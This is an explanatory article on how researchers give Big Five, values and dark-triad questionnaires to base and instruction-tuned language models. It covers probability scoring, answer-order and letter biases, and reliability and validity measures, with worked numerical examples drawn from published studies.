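# Personality Questionnaire Responses of Base and Instruction-Tuned Language Models

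## How is a personality questionnaire given to a language model?

A personality questionnaire is a list of short statements, and a person rates how well each one describes them. Psychologists combine the ratings to estimate traits such as extraversion. Since about 2022, researchers have given the same questionnaires to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and scored the replies much as they would score a person's. Most of these studies test only finished chatbots. A smaller group also tests the raw model from which a developer built the chatbot, and compares the two. The comparison bears on whether a chatbot's apparent character comes from the human writing the model first learned from or from the later training that turned it into an assistant.

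### Base models and tuned models

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens w₁, …, wₙ₋₁, it computes a probability P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁) for every token wₙ that could come next. To write text, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. Researchers can also supply a finished continuation and calculate its probability under the model. Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) point out in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* that both uses rely on the same operation, computing probabilities over tokens.

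Developers first pretrain a language model on books, web pages and code, adjusting its parameters so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. The result is a base model, which only continues text. Given the opening of a news story, it tends to produce more of the story. It may answer a question, or it may follow the question with more questions, because questions come in lists on many web pages.

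Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. In instruction tuning, developers collect requests and good replies, then continue next-token training on those examples. Preference training usually follows. In its classic form, people compare several replies to the same request, developers train a second model to predict which reply people would prefer, and they then adjust the language model towards replies that the second model scores highly. The resulting tuned model and its base model form a matched pair.

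Post-training also introduces the chat template, a fixed layout for conversations. Special markers show where the user's message starts and ends and where the assistant's reply should begin. These markers appear in nearly every post-training example but rarely or never in a base model's training data.

### The questionnaires

Most studies measure the Big Five, five broad personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. The Big Five Inventory (BFI-44) has 44 short items, such as "I see myself as someone who is talkative", which respondents rate from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). The IPIP-NEO has 300 items, 60 for each trait. Respondents rate items such as "prefer variety to routine" from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate". Serapio-García and colleagues suspect that the IPIP-NEO is harder for a language model because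 it describes habits and situations, while the BFI relies on adjectives that almost name the trait.

Values, unlike traits, concern what a person considers important. Researchers usually measure them with the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40), which is based on psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic values, such as power, security and benevolence. Each item briefly describes a person, and the respondent rates their similarity to that person on a six-point scale. One item for power, in gender-neutral wording, begins "It is important to them to be rich."

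The dark triad is three socially unwelcome traits: Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate), narcissism and psychopathy. Researchers often measure it with the Short Dark Triad (Jones and Paulhus, 2014), which uses a five-point agreement scale. One of its Machiavellianism items is "It's not wise to tell your secrets."

Most of these questionnaires include both forward-keyed items, where agreement raises the trait score, and reverse-keyed items, where agreement lowers it. For extraversion, "is talkative" is forward-keyed and "I don't talk a lot" is reverse-keyed. On a five-point scale, the scorer replaces an answer x to a reverse-keyed item with 6 − x before averaging. Test designers mix the two kinds to detect people who agree with everything. Someone who answers 4 to every statement scores 4 on the forward-keyed items and 2 on the reverse-keyed ones, so if the test has equal numbers of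 each, the average is an uninformative 3.

Including reverse-keyed items matters a good deal for language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of internal consistency with a maximum of 1, for the BFI-44 extraversion items across 25 models. Alpha was 0.932 for the forward-keyed items alone, which would be excellent for a human sample, but 0.167 for the full scale, which includes the reversed items. Models that agreed more strongly that they were outgoing did not generally disagree more strongly that they were quiet.

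Psychologists judge a test by its reliability and validity, and research on models and questionnaires uses the same criteria. *Self-assessment, Exhibition, and Recognition* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a review of the field, defines reliability as the consistency of results over repetitions and validity as the extent to which a test measures what it claims to measure. A kitchen scale that always shows 200 grams too much is reliable but not valid. Similarly, a model could rate itself agreeable on every relevant item, in every wording, and still not behave agreeably in other tasks. A test cannot be valid without being reliable, because answers that vary at random don't measure anything.

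### From item to prompt

To give a questionnaire to a language model, the researcher has to write the instructions, the item and the scale into a prompt, and there are many ways to do it. Serapio-García and colleagues split each prompt into a preamble, the item, and a closing part that sets out the options. In the preamble, they told the model to respond in keeping with a short biography, such as that of someone who works in an animal shelter and likes mushroom ravioli. They wrote 50 biographies, 5 introductory phrases and 5 versions of the closing part, which gave 1,250 prompts per item. With 419 items from the personality tests and related questionnaires, this required 523,750 answers from each model.

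Such numbers are needed because reliability and validity depend on how responses vary across respondents, such as whether those who score high on one item also score high on another. A model given one prompt is only one respondent. The biographies turn it into a simulated population, so correlations can be computed, but the results then describe the model and the biographies together.

Researchers also vary the order and labels of the answer options, because models can favour an option for its position or label. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, present every scale once from high to low and once from low to high, and average the two results. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026), which tests 13 tuned models on the BFI and the Short Dark Triad, uses five sets of option symbols, from ordinary numerals and letters to arbitrary codes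 such as "x1".

Researchers also choose whether to present the items one at a time or all together. Separate prompts keep earlier answers from influencing later ones, whereas human respondents remember what they have just said.

### Sampling text

The simplest way to get an answer is to have the model write a response to the prompt, then have a script or a person find the chosen option in it. Because the program draws tokens at random, the same prompt can yield different answers, so researchers repeat each item many times and average the results. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At zero, the program always chooses the most probable token, and at higher values it chooses unlikely tokens more often.

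The chosen option is not always easy to extract from a model's text. Wen and colleagues list search patterns, purpose-built parsers and token probabilities among the methods researchers have used. Many tuned models also decline to discuss their own opinions or experiences. To avoid such refusals, researchers have told the model to answer with only a number, reworded items in the third person or given the model a role to play. Each workaround changes the test slightly.

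### Reading the probabilities

In the second method, the prompt ends where the answer should begin, and the researcher records the probability the model assigns to each option token there instead of having it write an answer. For example, suppose a model assigns the probabilities in the second column below to options 1 to 5 for the BFI item "is talkative". All the numbers are made up.

| Option | Probability of the token (made up) | After renormalising | Option × share |
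|---|---|---|---|
| 1, disagree strongly | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2, disagree a little | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 3, neither | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4, agree a little | 0.16 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| 5, agree strongly | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 1.00 | 3.45 |

The five options together hold only 0.40 of the probability. The other 0.60 sits on tokens that are no answer at all, such as a line break or the word "I". To renormalise, the researcher divides each option's probability by 0.40, so that the shares add up to 1. Multiplying each option by its share and adding up gives the expected score:

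E = (1 × 0.05) + (2 × 0.15) + (3 × 0.25) + (4 × 0.40) + (5 × 0.15) = 3.45

Had the item been reverse-keyed, the score would have been 6 − 3.45 = 2.55.

Sampling would give the same result, but more slowly. A thousand draws of the first token at temperature 1 would yield about 400 digits, with an average of about 3.45. The two methods give different results when the model does not begin its reply with the option, or when the researcher uses another temperature.

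Some researchers keep only the most probable option, which here is 4. Serapio-García and colleagues did this by ranking the options by probability for Google's PaLM models. For the other models, where access to probabilities varied, they used constrained decoding, which blocks every token except the permitted options and selects the most probable of those. A model that spreads its probability evenly across the options has an expected score of 3 on every item, forward or reversed, so it looks like a person of moderate temperament even though it has expressed no preference. Keeping only the top option can instead exaggerate a preference, because the response is recorded as "agree strongly" even when option 5 is only slightly more probable than the next option.

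Researchers usually test base models by reading the probabilities of the option tokens, which are always available, because sampling yields few usable answers. OpenAI says on its developer page for *davinci-002* that its base models are not trained to follow instructions. Given an item and a scale, a base model may write a number, but it may just as plausibly write the next item of the questionnaire or a paragraph about how psychologists use it.

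### What can make a matched comparison unfair

That last advantage can also mislead, because renormalising produces a score even when the model is very unlikely to answer with one of the options. If every made-up probability in the table were divided by a hundred, the options would hold only 0.004 of the total and the model would almost never generate a rating, but the expected score would still be 3.45. A table of scores alone would not show that a tuned model put 0.99 on the options and its base model 0.004. Reporting the total probability on the options next to each score would show the difference. The total can also look low because many models have separate tokens for "4" and for "4" with a space before it, and a researcher who reads the wrong one misses most of the probability.

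The chat template makes it harder to compare base and tuned models. If the tuned model gets its prompt inside the template and the base model gets plain text, both the training and the input differ, so either could explain a difference in scores. Removing the template from both makes the inputs identical, but it tests the tuned model in a format its developers didn't intend. Adding the template to both gives the base model markers it has hardly seen. The most informative design is probably to run the tuned model both with and without its template, since the gap between the two runs shows how much the template alone affects the scores.

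The wording of a prompt can also favour one type of model. A prompt that tells the model to match a biography and then rate a statement is an instruction, and post-training teaches models to follow instructions. A base model may therefore do badly on it because of the instruction rather than anything to do with personality.

A tuned model's most probable first token often does not match the answer it writes out. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) put 414 questions about public issues to six tuned models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families, ten times each with the options shuffled. They compared the option with the highest first-token probability to the option chosen in the model's written reply, which they identified using a classifier trained on replies they had labelled by hand. The two differed in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest.

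A tuned model's first-token probabilities can differ from its written answer partly because the model may open with "Sure" before giving its choice. Refusals matter more. The smallest Llama 2 model declined to answer 51.4% of the time, and a researcher who read only the probabilities of the substantive options would have recorded an opinion in those cases too. Stricter instructions reduced the mismatch for most of the models but did not remove it, and an example of the desired format could even make it worse. When the example ended with "C" as the answer, the largest Llama 2 model chose C about 85% of the time by the first-token method, compared with 32.1% when the prompt only asked it to start with a letter. Its written answers were spread more evenly. This effect of examples complicates testing base models, because an example is the obvious way to get one to reply in the right format.

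Wang and colleagues also tested how consistent the answers stayed when the options were reordered. In five of the six models, the written answers were more consistent than the first-token answers. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), reached the same conclusion with a wider range of changes to the prompt. It found the two methods about equally robust only in a Mistral model, the one model whose first tokens matched its text. For matched pairs, this suggests that first-token scoring, if anything, understates how consistent a tuned model is. This calls for some caution, because a model that refuses every time is also perfectly consistent. Both studies tested only tuned models, and Wang and colleagues asked about opinions and general knowledge, so the size of the mismatch between first tokens and text on personality items is still unknown.

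### The first tests of untuned models

The earliest studies had few of these safeguards and used quite different methods. In *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models*, Karra, Nguyen and Tulabandhula (2022) offered no answer options. They prompted each model with fifty Big Five statements, one at a time, and had it continue each statement thirty times. A separate classifier then scored how far each continuation expressed one or the other end of a trait, and they converted its probabilities to a scale from 1 to 5. For instance, GPT-2 continued "I don't talk a lot" in one run with "I'm more of an introvert".

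Prompting with a questionnaire statement suits a base model, which is trained to continue text, but it is less clear what the scores measure. A model that coherently continues a statement about being quiet will write like a quiet person, and one that continues a statement about being full of ideas will write like an inventive person, so the scores may reflect the statement rather than the model. A result from Karra and colleagues is consistent with this. Text that GPT-2 wrote without a questionnaire prompt had almost the same trait distribution as a sample of the web text behind its training. For extraversion, the distance between the two was 0.048 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it rose to 0.630 when the questionnaire statements were used as prompts. Karra and colleagues argue instead that web text is mostly factual and that the statements are needed to draw out the model's traits. Both explanations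 fit the results. Separating them would require comparing the model's continuations of forward- and reverse-keyed statements to see whether they ever contradict the prompt.

Karra and colleagues say they exclude tuned models, but a 2023 revision of their paper includes GPT-3.5-Turbo, which OpenAI trained with human feedback. It scored higher than GPT-3 on four traits and the same on openness. The largest gap was in emotional stability, the opposite of neuroticism, where GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 3.79 and GPT-3 scored 2.79. This is a weak early hint of what tuning might do, because scores varied by about a point within each model and the two models are not a strictly matched pair.

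Other researchers stayed closer to the questionnaire format. *Do GPT Language Models Suffer From Split Personality Disorder?* (2024) describes an early example, the Machine Personality Inventory, which uses Big Five items with an agreement scale. Its developers gave it to models including GPT-Neo, GPT-NeoX and GPT-3, and found human-like scores and internal consistency, especially in the GPT family.

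Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg (2022), in *Who is GPT-3?*, sampled numerical answers from a GPT-3 model that they call DaVinci. They used the HEXACO, a 60-item inventory that adds honesty-humility to a modified Big Five, and a 21-item version of the Schwartz values scale. Each prompt contained the instructions, the scale and one statement, and ended with the word "Response:". They collected 100 answers per item at each of ten temperatures and one per item at temperature zero, and discarded the 1.73% of HEXACO answers that contained no number. The personality scores fell within the range of human samples, with honesty-humility at 3.75 and emotionality at 3.05 out of 5. When the model was asked for its age and gender, its answers averaged 27.5 for age and were female two times out of three.

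The values scale went less smoothly. When given each item alone, the model rated nearly every value as highly important, including both tradition and self-direction. Miotto and colleagues then included the earlier items and the model's own answers in the prompt. The score for conformity dropped from 4.51 to 2.17 out of 6 and security from 5.87 to 2.69, while stimulation, the value of novelty and excitement, barely changed, from 5.14 to 5.25. The new profile was more coherent by the standards of Schwartz's theory, but it differed from the first even though the model and questions were the same. They add that GPT-3's training data quite possibly included both questionnaires, along with the research papers that describe a normal result.

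It is doubtful whether Miotto and colleagues tested a base model. They mention a limit of 4,000 tokens per request, about twice what the original GPT-3 allowed, which fits a later version named text-davinci-002. According to *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the online forum LessWrong that relays OpenAI's description of its models, the company had fine-tuned that version on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that human raters gave the top score. If "DaVinci" was that version, one of the best-known early studies of GPT-3's personality describes a fine-tuned model.

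## Do base models respond to the question or to the order and labels of the answers?

A model's option probabilities can be turned into a score even if they would be the same for a different item. A separate test is therefore needed to show whether a base model responds to the item, and the most thorough one comes from survey research. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave language models 25 multiple-choice questions from the American Community Survey, a US Census Bureau household survey on topics such as age, schooling, health insurance and income. The paper's 2024 revision covers 43 base and tuned models, from 110 million to 175 billion parameters.

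### The census test

Each prompt contained one question, the options behind the letters A, B and so on, and the word "Answer:". Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues read the probability of each letter and renormalised. They then measured how evenly a model spread its probability over the k options, using normalised entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ) / log k

The entropy H is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when all options have equal shares. Among people, it depends heavily on the question. Answers to the question about sex split almost evenly, so H is close to 1, whereas most people answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year, so H is low. Each base model, however, had roughly the same entropy on every question, and larger models had higher entropy than smaller ones regardless of the question.

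To find out why, the researchers shuffled the answers while keeping the letters in alphabetical order, so that "female" sometimes stood behind A and sometimes behind B. A model that chooses by content should then pick each letter equally often. They defined A-bias as the departure from that:

A-bias = P(model picks "A", averaged over orders) − 1/k

They call this an absolute deviation, but the formula can give negative values. With two options, a model that always picks A scores +0.5 and one that never picks it scores −0.5. Every model showed substantial A-bias, and those with a few billion parameters or fewer picked A almost regardless of which answer it labeled. If "female" were listed before "male", GPT-2 would appear to represent a population with far too many women.

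The remedy, borrowed from human survey research, is to average over answer orders. For each question, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran every possible order of the answers (up to 5,000 for the longest lists, and up to 50 for OpenAI's models) and averaged the probability that each answer received. After this adjustment, the base models' entropy was close to 1 on every question and at every size. The earlier differences between small and large models had come mostly from how strongly each model favoured certain letters.

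Suppose a model gives the first letter probability p₁, the second p₂ and so on, whatever the answers are. Over all orders, each answer appears under each letter equally often, so its average probability is (p₁ + … + pₖ)/k, which is 1/k. A model that ignores the content therefore gives exactly uniform averages. A uniform result does not prove that a model ignores the content, since it could have good reason to think two answers equally likely. That explanation is plausible for a question about a stranger's sex, but hardly for one about whether the stranger has just given birth.

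After averaging, the tuned models' entropy varied much more from question to question than the base models' did, so the content of the questions had some effect. Their answers still did not represent the US population well. Tuning brought the answers clearly closer to the census figures only in the larger models, and even GPT-4, the closest match, was nearer to the census than to a uniform distribution on just 6 of the 25 questions.

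A further experiment separated the effect of the letter from that of the position by shuffling both, so that "B. Female" could come first. The base models in this test showed both kinds of bias on most questions. Letter bias was more common and persisted more in large models, while position bias shrank as models got larger. The researchers suspected that the models favored A because English sentences often begin with it. When they replaced B with I, an even more common opening word, the small models switched to I, as one would expect of systems trained to continue text. Choosing labels of similar frequency, such as R, S and N, reduced the letter bias somewhat but increased the position bias, so the researchers found no neutral set of labels.

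These results come from a demographic survey, and the size of the bias may well differ on a personality test. The census asks for facts about "this person", and its options change from question to question, whereas a personality item asks for a self-rating on a scale that stays the same throughout. Personality researchers also list options behind labels and read the probabilities of those labels, so the procedure carries over, and there is some evidence that the result does too. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues repeated the test on about 1,500 questions from American opinion polls and 2,300 from international attitude surveys, leaving out OpenAI's models, and found similar results. Rewording the prompt in eight ways, including as an interview, changed little.

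### A neutral score from a model that ignores the item

On a rating scale, a model's preference for certain answer letters looks like a personality trait. For example, a made-up model might give options A to E the probabilities below for every item, including "is talkative".

| Letter | Probability | Points if A is "strongly disagree" | Points × probability | Points if A is "strongly agree" | Points × probability |
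|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 | 5 | 2.00 |
| B | 0.25 | 2 | 0.50 | 4 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.15 | 3 | 0.45 | 3 | 0.45 |
| D | 0.12 | 4 | 0.48 | 2 | 0.24 |
| E | 0.08 | 5 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Score | | | 2.23 | | 3.77 |

The model will seem rather quiet if a researcher lists "strongly disagree" first and rather sociable if the researcher lists "strongly agree" first. Averaging the two scores gives 3.00, which looks like a neutral personality. But the model would have answered any other statement the same way it answered "is talkative". Its A-bias is 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20.

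Averaging can still reveal a weak response to the item. Suppose a second made-up model has the same preference for early letters but also leans slightly towards agreeing. With "strongly disagree" first, its probabilities are 0.36, 0.24, 0.15, 0.14 and 0.11, for a score of 2.40. With "strongly agree" first, they are 0.44, 0.26, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, for a score of 3.94. The average is 3.17, so the model leans towards agreement by 0.17 of a point, which the 1.54-point difference between the two orders had hidden.

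The average should be reported with the separate scores for each order. A model that put all its probability on "neither agree nor disagree" in both orders would answer consistently and score 3.00 both times. Its average would be the same as that of a model that scored 2.23 in one order and 3.77 in the other.

### Option-order symmetry in personality tests

Song, Gupta and colleagues (2023) ran this check on base models with real personality items in *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?*. They used about a thousand short Big Five statements, such as "You love to daydream", with five options from "very accurate" to "very inaccurate", and recorded the most probable option. The five models ranged from GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) to OPT-30B (30 billion). Their criterion, option-order symmetry, requires the answer to an item to stay the same when the options are reversed.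 They treat this as a necessary condition for a reliable test because earlier studies had found that people meet it.

With the options lettered A to E, no model met this criterion. GPT-NeoX-20B's neuroticism score was 3.60 in the original order, above the human average of 2.80, and 2.38 in the reverse order, below it. In the original order, the model chose A, "very accurate", for 98.9% of the statements. In the reverse order, A means "very inaccurate", and a model that chooses it for every neuroticism item scores 2.38.

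The researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities of the option wordings themselves, corrected for length. Now all five models gave essentially the same answers in both orders, but four of them answered "very accurate" to every single statement, and GPT-NeoX-20B answered "very inaccurate" to 99.8% of them. The four had identical profiles, with 3.38 for openness and 3.62 for neuroticism, because the scores came from the questionnaire. If a share f of a trait's items is forward-keyed, a respondent who always answers "very accurate" gets 5 on those and 1 on the rest:

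score = 5f + 1(1 − f) = 1 + 4f

A neuroticism score of 3.62 therefore reflects only the share of neuroticism items that are forward-keyed, about 65%. All of these averages would look plausible as human results.

As a last check, Song and colleagues left the statement blank, and each model picked the option it usually picked when there was a statement to rate. They then divided each option's probability by its probability in the blank prompt. This made the choices more varied, which suggests that the statements had been shifting the probabilities a little. But the corrected answers again depended on the order of the options. For example, GPT-Neo's conscientiousness score was 3.14 in one order and 3.60 in the other.

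The study tested old and mostly small models, and it recorded only the top option, which hides any change that leaves the top option the same. It is less useful for judging base models in general than for showing that a model can pass the order test perfectly while ignoring every item.

The follow-up study *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli, 2023) tested only chat models because base models did not answer the items. It gave 300 Big Five items to ChatGPT and the three Llama 2 chat models, using three prompts from earlier studies, each with the scale in both directions. With a bare scale from 1 to 5, the smallest Llama 2 model scored 2.37 for extraversion when 1 meant "agree" and 4.70 when 5 did. The same change raised ChatGPT's score from 2.47 to 3.60. With lettered options, the largest Llama 2 model's extraversion score barely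 changed (4.23 and 4.17), but its agreeableness score rose from 3.47 to 4.00.

The levels of these scores are less reliable than the gaps between them. With the lettered options reversed, ChatGPT scored between 3.93 and 4.05 on all five traits, including neuroticism, and its scores on the 60 items for most traits hardly differed. This suggests that ChatGPT gave one fixed answer regardless of the item, and Gupta and colleagues do not describe any recoding of reverse-keyed items. The gaps still show that tuned models can also fail the order test, by more than a full point on a five-point scale.

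### Does tuning remove the bias?

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found A-bias about as strong in tuned models as in base models. In *RBCorr*, however, Bhatt and Ivanova (2026) found that tuned models usually distributed their answers more evenly than their base models did, and larger models more evenly than smaller ones. They tested six matched pairs of base and tuned models from the Falcon 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 families. They measured bias as the total variation distance between the overall distribution of a model's answers and an even one. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions, so 0 means no bias.

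They report full figures for one pair of small models, Llama 3.1 8B and its Instruct version. The Instruct version was less biased on all ten datasets, although the gap ranged from large to trivial.

| Task | Bias, base model | Bias, tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, reading comprehension (bAbI) | 0.410 | 0.131 |
| Yes/no, everyday knowledge (EWoK) | 0.305 | 0.122 |
| Three options, whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 0.333 | 0.305 |
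| Four options, science exam questions (MMLU) | 0.146 | 0.068 |
| Four options, social science exam questions (MMLU) | 0.038 | 0.021 |

The census prompt had no worked examples, while the prompts behind these figures had an instruction and two solved examples, which show the model what an answer looks like. Probably more important, every question in *RBCorr* has a right answer. When a model strongly favors the right answer, a slight bias toward another letter will not change its choice. The tuned Llama was more accurate than its base model on all ten datasets, so some of the drop in bias may reflect better knowledge or a better understanding of the task.

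Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, support this explanation. They asked 41 pretrained and post-trained models questions from 12 benchmarks with right answers, presenting each question once for every rotation of its options. If the share of answers falling on each letter is uneven, the unevenness breaks down exactly into two parts:

spread of letter shares = flip rate × positional skew

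The flip rate is the share of questions on which the chosen answer changes with the order of the options, and the positional skew is how unevenly the answers to those questions are spread across the letters. The flip rate fell as accuracy rose (a rank correlation of −0.95), and flips were concentrated on questions where the two leading options were close in probability. For example, when asked what type of energy a radiator gives off, Phi-3-mini, a small tuned model, picked A in all four orders. "Heat" still held 32% to 44% of the probability when it was not labelled A, so the model gave the correct answer some weight, but not enough to outweigh its preference for A.

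A personality item has no right answer of this kind. A base model has no particular reason to rate "is talkative" as accurate or inaccurate, so its leading options are likely to have similar probabilities, and their letters can determine which one it picks. If so, the census result is the better guide to how base models handle personality questionnaires. This reasoning is weaker for tuned models, because post-training may have taught them a standard way to describe themselves, which would work much like a right answer.

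Opinion questions offer a test between these extremes, since they too have no right answer. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) altered Pew Research Center poll questions in ways known to sway people, then sampled 50 answers to each version from nine models. To test the effect of response order, they reversed the options of 271 questions. A positive number on their scale means that answers shifted towards the top of the list, as people's answers do when the list is written.

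| Llama 2 size | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 24.9 | −9.8 |
| 13 billion | 45.8 | −9.3 |
| 70 billion | 5.1 | −0.5 |

In each pair, the chat model reacted less to the order than the base model, even though the questions had no right answers, and the direction of the effect changed from positive to negative. Tuning did not always reduce the effect, however. Solar, another company's instruction-tuned version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, scored −9.7, further from zero than its base model. The chat models were also more sensitive to typing errors and scrambled letters, which people tend to read past. In 23 of the 29 comparisons where such errors significantly affected both models in a pair, the effect was larger for the chat model. Tjuatja and colleagues conclude that the models' sensitivities do not generally resemble those of human respondents, so a correction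 designed for people may not work for them.

Later work also finds the bias in tuned models, especially small ones. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), reversing the response scale shifted Phi-3-mini's average survey answers by about 0.20 on a 0-to-1 scale (0.8 points on a five-point scale), in favor of later options. *From Raw Corpora to Domain Benchmarks* (2025) reports pronounced option bias in the 7-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 and OLMo 2. Training meant to remove the bias has not fully done so. In *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026), a model trained to answer consistently across option orders gave consistent answers on one benchmark only 45.5% of the time when the display order changed, compared with 79.0% when only the labels changed.

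The strongest current models are much steadier, at least on exam questions. Ok and colleagues gave three recent OpenAI models 535 exam questions and compared how often their answers changed when the options were reordered and when the same question was repeated with the options in the same order. GPT-6.1 Sol changed its answer 1.6% of the time after reordering and 1.7% after a repeat. Reordering made a clear difference only for GPT-6 Luna, which changed its answer 21.0% of the time after reordering and 16.8% after a repeat. These results don't show whether the models are as steady on questions about themselves, since accuracy helps most on exam questions.

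### What averaging over orders can and cannot repair

Averaging over answer orders fully cancels a preference for a letter or position only if every option appears equally often in every position. Questionnaire studies rarely do this, because a scale that runs from "agree" to "strongly disagree" to "neither" would be strange to read. They usually present the scale only forwards and backwards. The 2025 study by Song and colleagues did this, and gave both models in each matched pair the same plain prompts without a chat template.

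Averaging over the original and reversed answer orders corrects the mean but not the spread. In the worked example, the content-blind model averages exactly 3.00, but its averaged probabilities are 0.24, 0.185, 0.15, 0.185 and 0.24. These suggest a respondent who slightly prefers extreme answers, although the model only prefers the letter A. Reversal pairs each letter with its mirror image, A with E and B with D, so a preference that changes steadily from the first letter to the last cancels out, but a preference for outer letters over inner ones remains. Ok and colleagues show the same for a related method that multiplies the probabilities from the two orders. On their four-option questions, about half of a typical model's letter preference remained after reversal.

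They also found that combining an order of the answer options with its reverse considerably reduced the number of order-dependent answers, but about two in five of the newly stable answers were wrong. Researchers can find such errors on an exam by checking the answer key, but a personality questionnaire has no key, so they would see only that the answers had become more consistent.

Researchers cannot reliably measure a model's letter preference once and subtract it from later tests. Bhatt and Ivanova applied such corrections in new settings and counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of the benefit. About 22% of transfers between datasets succeeded, as did about 10% of those between models or between prompt formats. The preference depends on the combination of model, questions and wording, so researchers have to measure it on the questionnaire they are using.

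The same applies to newer personality tests made for language models. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests base models on TRAIT, a set of 8,000 multiple-choice questions covering the Big Five and the dark triad, and takes the most probable of four letters as the answer. It repeats the questions in six prompt formats, which guards against the effects of wording. But if a model tends to pick A in all six formats, averaging the results won't remove that bias unless the order of the options also varies.

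Averaging over answer orders does not remove a preference for an option's wording. The base models that answered "very accurate" to everything did so wherever the phrase appeared in the list. Reverse-keyed items reveal this preference, but reordering the options does not.

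## How much more consistent are the answers after tuning?

Tuned models are usually less affected than base models by the order of the answer options, and they were also steadier in most other comparisons. But the studies use "consistent" to mean four different things, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

### Four kinds of consistency

Repeat stability means that a model gives the same answer when it is given the identical prompt again. This is mainly a concern at temperatures above zero. Prompt stability means that the answer to an item stays the same when something around the item changes, such as the wording of the instructions, the preceding items, or a situation described in the prompt.

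Internal consistency is measured across several items. For example, a respondent who agrees with "is talkative" should disagree with "I don't talk a lot". Agreement between tests is measured across two questionnaires. Respondents who score high for extraversion on one should also score high on the other. Measuring either one requires many respondents, or many different prompts to stand in for them.

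A model that answers 4 to every item has perfect repeat and prompt stability, although its answers to forward- and reverse-keyed items contradict each other. Researchers can't compute its internal consistency in the usual way, because the formula requires answers that vary. Serapio-García and colleagues had to drop two items before computing the reliability of one tuned PaLM model, because the model gave the same answer to those items in all 1,250 prompts.

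### Alpha and the two kinds of validity

Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of internal consistency, compares the variance of single items with the variance of the total score. For a scale with k items:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / σ²ₜₒₜₐₗ)

Here σ₁² is the variance of the answers to item 1 across respondents, after reverse-keyed items have been flipped, and σ²ₜₒₜₐₗ is the variance of the respondents' total scores. If the items are uncorrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If the items rise and fall together, the variance of the total is much larger than that sum, and alpha approaches 1. If some items fall as others rise, the variance of the total is smaller than the sum, and alpha becomes negative.

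Alpha also depends on the length of the scale. If all items have the same variance and an average correlation of r̄ with each other, the formula becomes:

α = k·r̄ / (1 + (k − 1)·r̄)

Serapio-García and colleagues call an alpha below 0.50 unacceptable and one of 0.90 or more excellent. The IPIP-NEO has 60 items per trait, so an average correlation between items of only 0.10 gives an alpha of 0.87, and 0.21 gives 0.94. An alpha above 0.9 therefore shows that the answers have something in common, but the answers to any two items may be only weakly correlated.

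Convergent validity is the agreement between two tests of the same trait. Serapio-García and colleagues measure it with Pearson's correlation:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²)

In this formula, xᵢ is respondent i's score for a trait on the IPIP-NEO, yᵢ is the same respondent's score for that trait on the BFI, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. The average correlation across the five traits must be at least 0.60.

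A high correlation is not enough, because a respondent who gives flattering answers throughout will score high on every agreeable-sounding scale, and the scales will then all correlate. Discriminant validity guards against this. A measure of extraversion should go together with another measure of extraversion much more closely than with a measure of, say, conscientiousness. For each trait, the researchers subtract the average size of its correlations with the other traits on the other test:

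Δ = r(same trait) − mean |r(different traits)|

Each trait has eight such comparisons: four of its IPIP-NEO score with the other BFI traits, and four of its BFI score with the other IPIP-NEO traits. The test passes if Δ, averaged over the five traits, is at least 0.40.

### Six matched pairs under 1,250 prompts

Serapio-García and colleagues tested 18 models, 12 of which form six matched pairs. The peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025), also concludes that the evidence of reliability and validity is stronger for larger models and for tuned models. The table shows the lowest and highest alpha among the five IPIP-NEO traits, the average convergent correlation r and the average Δ. Each cell gives the base model first and the tuned model second.

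| Pair | Alpha, base | Alpha, tuned | r, base → tuned | Δ, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | −0.55 to 0.67 | 0.84 to 0.96 | 0.05 → 0.87 | −0.24 → 0.41 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.03 to 0.05 | 0.76 to 0.85 | −0.01 → 0.59 | −0.03 → 0.15 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.87 to 0.93 | −0.01 → 0.82 | −0.05 → 0.29 |
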